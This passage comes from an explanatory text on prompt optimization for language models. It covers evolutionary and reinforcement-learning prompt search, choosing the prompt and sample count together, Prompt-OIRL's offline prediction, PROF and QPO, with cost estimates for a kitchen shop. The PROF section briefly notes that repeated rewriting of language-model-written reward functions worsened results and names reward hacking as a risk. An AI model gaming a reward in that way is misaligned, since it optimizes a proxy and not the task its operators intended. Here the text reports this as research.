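Other methods search for one good prompt per task. GEPA, an evolutionary method, has a language model read records of failed attempts and propose revised prompts, then keeps the versions that do well and revises them further. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested GEPA and five other optimizers on chess puzzles with eight models. GEPA gave the best results for four models. The largest gain was 7.57 percentage points, from the optimizer SIMBA on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Only four models had any statistically significant gain.

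One can also train the model that writes the prompts. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts for a larger one whose parameters stay fixed. The small model learns from both scores and written criticism. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 90% on logic-heavy reasoning and from 74% to 91% on tasks that require tools, and that the method outperformed GEPA with fewer samples.

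Such training may be necessary for larger gains, because models aren't very good at revising their own prompts. *RLPE* (2026) had several models write prompts for reasoning tasks, then revise the prompts after seeing the results. The revisions brought only limited gains, although better prompts existed.

### The best prompt depends on the number of samples

Prompt optimizers usually test one response per prompt. Mahmud and colleagues show that this can select the wrong prompt for a system that draws several. Suppose two prompts have the following success rates on two questions, and the system takes a majority vote among ten answers:

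| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average, one answer | Average, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 63% |
| Prompt 2 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 77% |

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than the wrong one. It raises Prompt 2's success rate on both questions, but makes Prompt 1 worse on the first. (The figures assume that all wrong answers agree with one another.)

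Best-of-N can also reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose one prompt always produces replies with a reward of 6, while another produces a 9 a quarter of the time and a 3 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 6 against 4.5. With eight samples, the second prompt yields at least one 9 in 90% of cases, and its best reply averages 8.4, against 6 for the first.

Mahmud and colleagues choose the prompt and the number of samples together. Their program tries many combinations, estimates the reward of each after subtracting the cost of the samples, discards the worse half, and repeats until one remains. It saves calls by reusing responses. For example, 32 responses to the same prompt can also serve as eight separate tests of best-of-4.

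The method was tested on Llama-3.3-70B, using only its text output, with 20 to 48 candidate prompts per real task. Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together improved the cost-adjusted reward by up to 25% over choosing the prompt first and the number of samples afterwards, and by up to 50% over optimizing the prompt alone. The search found good combinations with as few as 5,000 calls, which would cost the shop about $23 at the assumed prices.

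### Small gains on large models

A better prompt doesn't always make much difference. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three prompt optimizers, including the one from Cheng and colleagues, on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were classifying film reviews by sentiment, sorting news by topic, summarising chats and simplifying sentences.

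Average gains ranged from 0.83 to 1.10% on DeepSeek V3, depending on the task, and from 0.94 to 2.81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are percentages of the starting score, so a rise in accuracy from 56.0 to 56.6% counts as a gain of about 1.1%. On a test set of 500 reviews, that is three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Some optimized prompts did worse than the originals.

The gains were smaller on larger models. For film reviews, the improvement was 12% on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 5.9% on one with 72 billion, and 1.1% on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion. Zhou and colleagues think larger models already understand what the simple prompt means.

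The tasks probably contributed to this result. The optimizers mostly replaced words with synonyms or made small clarifications, such as changing "identify the category of the text" to "identify the main topic of the content". These changes give a capable model almost no new information, whereas the shop's returns policy can give it a lot that it has no other way of getting.

Size also can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the models with significant gains on the chess puzzles. Zhou and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. The chess results do suggest that switching to a better model might be cheaper than a long prompt search and improve performance more. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which helped write the optimized prompts, scored 55.4% on the puzzles and was still stronger than the models given those prompts.

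### Making the improvement last

An optimized prompt keeps working as long as the shop keeps sending it, but the shop should test it again whenever the provider replaces the model. The history from in-context reinforcement learning helps only with the task that produced it, so twenty rounds on the blender email don't make the model better at answering the next customer.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tried to make such gains permanent by training the model to respond without the memory as it did with it, which is the conversion from prompt to parameter update in the table above. They collected prompts whose memory had led to a correct answer on training problems. The model then wrote new answers without the memory, and they trained it to give each token a probability closer to the one it gave with the memory present.

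They also tried ordinary SFT on correct answers from the same attempts, after the model rewrote them to remove references to earlier mistakes. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the correct answers | Training towards the model's own probabilities with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 58.2% | 63.0% |

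SFT slightly improved results in programming and science but lowered accuracy in mathematics by more than 7 points on both models. The more successful method needs token probabilities and gradients, which a hosted SFT service doesn't normally provide. A shop whose provider offers only hosted SFT can still upload its best replies from interactive prompting as demonstrations, but it should compare the fine-tuned model with the original on new emails before switching.

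## Can records of past prompts replace live trial and error?

A prompt search needs API calls for every test, and it usually produces a single prompt to use for all requests. Records of earlier calls might avoid both problems, because they already show which prompts worked on which questions. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) built a method called Prompt-OIRL on this idea in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*.

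Their examples show why one prompt may not work for every question. One question asks for the monthly payment on five phones at $150 each, with 2% interest, over three months. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $255 with no added instruction. When told to think step by step, it never divided by three and answered $765. On a question about a runner's speed, the model answered correctly only with that instruction.

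### From a log to a choice of prompt

Prompt-OIRL has three steps:

1. **Build the log.** A program sends each training question to a fixed model once with each of six prompts, and marks every answer right or wrong against a key. One prompt is just "The answer is:", two ask for step-by-step work, one asks for sub-questions, and two ask the model to imagine several experts.
2. **Train a small predictor.** An embedding model turns each question and each prompt into 1,536 numbers. A set of decision trees then learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right.
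3. **Choose a prompt.** For a new question, the predictor scores every candidate prompt. Only the highest-scoring one goes to the large model, which answers once.

If f(x, p) is the predictor's score for question x with prompt p, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

$$
-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,c)}\Big[c\,\log\sigma\big(f(x,p)\big)+(1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(f(x,p))\big)\Big]
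$$

This is the logistic loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model, with one prompt's score in place of the difference between two responses' scores. Training on a log of about 7,500 grade-school problems took 50 minutes on a laptop. The team also tried neural networks, but they tended to predict the same outcome for everything.

Both RLHF and Prompt-OIRL learn a reward from a fixed record and then optimise against it, but they differ in most other ways.

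| | RLHF | Prompt-OIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the record shows | which of two responses a person preferred | whether a model answered correctly with a given prompt |
| What the learned reward scores | a response | a prompt, before any response exists |
| What the optimisation changes | the policy's parameters | the text sent to the policy |
| New responses during optimisation | yes | no |

Sun and colleagues describe their method as aligning prompts with the language model's preferences. "Preferences" is a figure of speech here, since success means matching the answer key, and the log shows only which prompts work with one model. For a task without a key, such as the kitchen shop's emails, someone has to grade the replies, and the labels then reflect that person's preferences.

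### How much did it help?

The team tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and TigerBot-13B-Chat on three sets of arithmetic word problems: MAWPS, SVAMP and the harder GSM8K. They also prepared 110 prompts that weren't in the log, most written by GPT-4. One was "Like a bee pollinating flowers, let's gather the essence from each point". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

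| Prompts in the log | Best single logged prompt | Best logged prompt for each question | Best logged or new prompt for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

For each question, Prompt-OIRL uses the prompt its predictor picks as best. With one prompt in the log, this raised accuracy from 47.5% to 59.0%, a relative gain of 24.3%. But the 47.5% baseline is the average result of using one of the six prompts without comparing it to the others. Testing all six and keeping the best would have given 59.4%, slightly more than Prompt-OIRL.

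It's also unclear how the predictor could have learned to rank prompts from such a log. Every record contains the same 1,536 numbers for the prompt, so decision trees trained as the paper describes can't use them. The trees can learn which questions are hard, but not which prompt suits which question.

The result with five logged prompts is better evidence. Accuracy rose from 58.9% with the best fixed prompt to 64.1%, a relative gain of 8.8%. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the logged prompts, and the new prompts added 1.1 points.

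Copying a prompt that had worked on the most similar logged question did almost as well as using the decision trees. On one of the easier datasets with GPT-3.5, this simpler method scored 85.3%, compared with 85.5% for the decision trees choosing from the same six prompts and 71.8% for the best fixed prompt. This suggests that many test questions closely resembled questions in the log.

The team also tried training on pairs of prompts, one that had worked on a question and one that had failed on it. These pairs resemble the preference data in RLHF, but training on them scored only 72.5%. One possible reason is that a question yields no pairs if all six prompts succeed or all six fail.

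The full method helps most when the log matches the new questions. With a log from the same dataset, it beat the best fixed prompt by 17.7 points. The lead fell to 7.4 points with a log from the other easy dataset, and to 2.2 points with GSM8K's log.

### Where the predictor fails

Sun and colleagues compared their predictor with self-critique, in which the large model answers the question and then judges whether its answer is right. The table shows how often each method was right about whether GPT-3.5 had answered new questions correctly, with five prompts in Prompt-OIRL's log.

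| Dataset | Self-critique | Prompt-OIRL |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 66.2% | 96.0% |
| SVAMP | 80.1% | 96.2% |
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 65.6% |

On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, Prompt-OIRL and self-critique barely differed, and neither was much use. When Prompt-OIRL predicted a right answer, it was correct 65.7% of the time, almost the same as its overall accuracy. Self-critique shows the same pattern. A predictor that nearly always predicted "right" would produce this pattern, because both figures would then roughly equal the share of right answers.

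For LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, Prompt-OIRL's predictions were correct 72.6% of the time, compared with 20.5% for self-critique. Predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than either, at 75% or more, because even the best of the six prompts solved only 24.8% of the problems.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved 67.2% of the problems with the best single prompt, while at least one of the six prompts worked on 87.2%. Even the best possible predictor of which prompt will work probably couldn't close that whole gap. If a model's answers vary by chance, at least one of six attempts with the same prompt would also be right more often than a single attempt, and nothing in the question or the prompt would show in advance which attempt would succeed.

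### When does the log pay for itself?

Self-critique is expensive because the large model has to answer with all six prompts and then check all six answers. At 2023 prices for GPT-3.5, this cost $0.00558 per question, compared with $0.00041 for Prompt-OIRL. With 110 candidate prompts, self-critique cost $0.10237 per question and Prompt-OIRL cost $0.00062.

Building the log first requires paying for 60,000 calls if it covers 10,000 questions with six prompts each. Sun and colleagues give three different prices per call, so the break-even point depends on which price is used.

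| Price per call | Cost of the log | Questions needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | $6 | about 1,200 |
| $0.0004 | $24 | about 4,600 |
| $0.0006 | $36 | about 7,000 |

The $0.0004 figure comes from the same cost table as the savings, which makes 4,600 the most consistent estimate.

This calculation only applies to someone who would otherwise use self-critique. A user with one fixed prompt already pays about $0.0004 per question, so Prompt-OIRL would improve accuracy but save no money. The average gain with six prompts was 5.15 points, or 515 more right answers per 10,000 questions. Over 10,000 questions, a $24 log costs less than five cents per extra right answer. The user may already have the log, because finding the best fixed prompt also requires testing all six.

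A smaller log can be enough to beat the best fixed prompt. In a test with GPT-3.5 on SVAMP, cutting the log from 15,000 questions to 1,500 reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 82.7%, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed prompt.

For the shop, grading costs far more than API calls. Suppose it logs the replies that six prompts produce for each of 1,500 emails. Generating the 9,000 replies costs $41 at the prices assumed earlier. Grading them costs about $1,690 if someone paid $15 an hour spends 45 seconds on each.

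The shop's old transcripts can't replace this log because they contain human agents' replies and no prompts. Records of its API calls wouldn't help much either if every call used the same instructions, since they would cover only one prompt.

### Is this inverse reinforcement learning?

The "OIRL" in Prompt-OIRL stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward from behaviour, as maximum-entropy IRL does from how often demonstrators choose each option, but Prompt-OIRL's log already contains the reward, a 1 or 0 for every answer.

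By the usual definitions, that makes it a log for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the data for this method as fixed records that typically carry reward, value or advantage labels. Sun's own 2023 tutorial likewise distinguishes offline reinforcement learning, whose data include rewards, from offline inverse reinforcement learning, whose data don't.

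Sun and colleagues argue that the true reward can't be computed when choosing a prompt for a new question, because it requires an answer key and a call to the large model, neither of which is available at that point. They therefore learn a substitute reward and optimise against it, as inverse reinforcement learning does. They describe the problem as offline reinforcement learning and their solution as offline inverse reinforcement learning.

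But learning a reward model doesn't make a method inverse reinforcement learning. Without the success labels in the log, an inverse method could still treat the experts' choice of prompts as evidence about what works, but Prompt-OIRL would have nothing to learn from. "Offline prediction of success" would be a more accurate name. It would also make clear that the method can't use prompts saved without their results.

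### Writing a reward from one demonstration

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts with data without rewards, consisting of a large archive of simulated robot movements of unknown quality and a single expert example. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions as Python code.

PROF then tests each candidate without running the simulator. A good reward function should give the expert example at least as high a total reward as the other movements in the archive, and a higher total than copies of the example with random noise added. The candidate's score is the average of its pass rates on these two tests, with a 1% tolerance. For instance, pass rates of 95% and 85% give a score of 0.90.

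The language model then compares the best and worst candidates, suggests improvements and rewrites the code. After one or two rounds, the highest-scoring function labels the whole archive with rewards, and an ordinary offline method trains the robot's policy on the labeled data.

Policies trained with these rewards scored a total of 724.8 across nine walking and running datasets. Policies trained with the simulator's true rewards scored 692.4, and the strongest competing method scored 713.3. More rounds of rewriting eventually made the results worse, and the team names reward hacking as a risk. The team picked the expert example by its true reward, which someone with an unlabelled archive couldn't do.

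The experiments don't cover language, and the method would be hard to transfer to the shop's emails because tact, unlike a robot's speed, is hard to measure with code. The noise test would also be too easy, because a reward function could learn to reject emails with scrambled words and still be unable to tell a good apology from a bad one.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Prompt-OIRL can only choose from a list of prompts. *QPO* (Kong, Mao and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) trains GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to write a new prompt for each question.

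The first log contains 150 prompts, 30 written by experts or found by earlier methods and 120 rewritten by ChatGPT. Each record has a question, a prompt and a reward from 0 to 100. The reward combines the prompt's result on that question with its average accuracy on the whole task. For questions asked without examples, the reward also includes a penalty based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so building this log requires an API that returns log-probabilities.

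GPT-2 learns to reproduce each logged prompt from its question and reward. To get a good prompt for a new question, the program gives GPT-2 the question and a reward of 100. The program then tests some of the new prompts on the target model and adds the results to the log for another round of training.

QPO therefore isn't fully offline. It needs new responses from the target model, although an answer key replaces new human labels. Kong and colleagues call it offline because it queries the target model only between rounds of training. On a news classification task, these queries took 0.29 GPU-hours, compared with 1.76 for an older online search. The new records made up a small part of the final log, but without them, further training led to overfitting and lower accuracy.

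| Tasks and target model | Expert prompts | Prompt-OIRL | QPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language tasks, Llama 2 7B | 63.8% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 88.0% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 83.7% | 86.8% |

On GSM8K, Prompt-OIRL did slightly worse than a plain step-by-step prompt, which fits its predictor's poor results on that dataset.

On three language tasks, QPO, which uses rewards in training, reached 80.4%, while ordinary SFT on the better prompts in the log reached 79.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a log of good prompts matched to questions, so using rewards in training may matter less.

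### Logs from everyday use

A log from everyday use has a problem that these experiments mostly avoided. Suppose the shop's staff used a short prompt for easy emails and a detailed one for hard emails:

| Good replies | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy emails | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard emails | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All emails | 85% | 63.5% |

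The detailed prompt is better for both kinds of email, but the short one has the higher overall success rate because it mostly handled easy cases. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models trained on logs, such as those in Prompt-OIRL and QPO, overrate prompts that were mostly used on easy cases. This criticism applies more to logs that weren't designed as experiments than to Prompt-OIRL's original experiments, where the team tried every prompt on every question.

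Causal Prompt Optimization first estimates how well a model would do on a question regardless of the prompt, and which kinds of prompt people tend to use for such questions. It then looks for a relationship between prompts that were unusual for a question and results that were better or worse than expected. The method can correct for a question's difficulty only if the numbers describing the question reflect it.

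Chen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, data analysis and chart-making. It had the highest overall accuracy on all three, with the largest gains on hard questions. When they replaced the causal reward with an ordinary predictor and kept everything else the same, performance fell substantially.

*Contexting as Recommendation* (Zhu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing a prompt like recommending a film, with questions in place of viewers and prompts in place of films. Its predictor learns from pairs of prompts tried on the same question, using the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model. An easy question raises both prompts' results, so its difficulty largely cancels out when they are compared.

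The method then looks for questions that no prompt in the catalogue has solved. A language model revises the most promising prompt for them, and the method tests the revision on the target model. Like QPO, it therefore needs new calls to the target model while it learns. In a preliminary study, Zhu and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by meaning and optimised a prompt for each group. Using each group's own prompt scored 89.1 on average, compared with 84.6 for using the best of the five on every question. They report that the full method outperformed single-prompt optimisers and other methods that choose a prompt for each question.

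The evidence on strong models is limited. Sun and colleagues ran one test with GPT-4, in which choosing among six prompts raised accuracy from 93.0% to 97.6%. They note that a stronger model makes the predictor harder to train, because almost every prompt works and the log contains few failures. Current models make even fewer mistakes on arithmetic word problems, so any gains would have to come from harder tasks.

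### When the provider replaces the model

A log records which prompts worked with one model. On GSM8K, each of the three models did best with a different one of the six original prompts. If the provider replaces the model behind the API, the predictor will keep choosing prompts that suited the old one.

Kong and colleagues tested this by taking prompts learned from Llama 2 7B's log and using them with three other models. The table shows their results averaged over three language tasks, with no examples in the prompt.

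| Model answering | Expert prompts | Prompt-OIRL | QPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, which produced the log | 71.2% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.2% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.3% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.8% |

QPO still beat the expert prompts on average, which Kong and colleagues present as excellent transfer, but its lead fell from 9.2 points to between 1.7 and 2.4. The two larger models had less room for improvement, but GPT-Neo had more and still gained only 1.9 points. A new version of the same model might be more similar to the old one than these models are to each other, though Kong and colleagues didn't test that.

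*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem within a single training run, where predictions of a model's success rate on each question become less accurate if they lag behind changes to the model.

The shop also has only until the provider replaces the model to recover the cost of a log. At 2,000 emails a year, it would take between seven months and three and a half years to reach the break-even points calculated above, and the provider may well change the model before then. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which delays the problem.

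After a change, the shop can check the old predictor before paying for a new log. It could have the new model answer 500 emails twice, once with the prompt the predictor picks and once with the best fixed prompt. The 1,000 replies would cost about $5, and grading them about $190. If the predictor's prompts no longer produce better replies than the fixed prompt, the shop can collect a new log of 1,500 emails for roughly $1,730.

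By contrast, if the shop has a reward model that scores replies, it can check the reward model on a sample and then keep using it to choose among the new model's replies.
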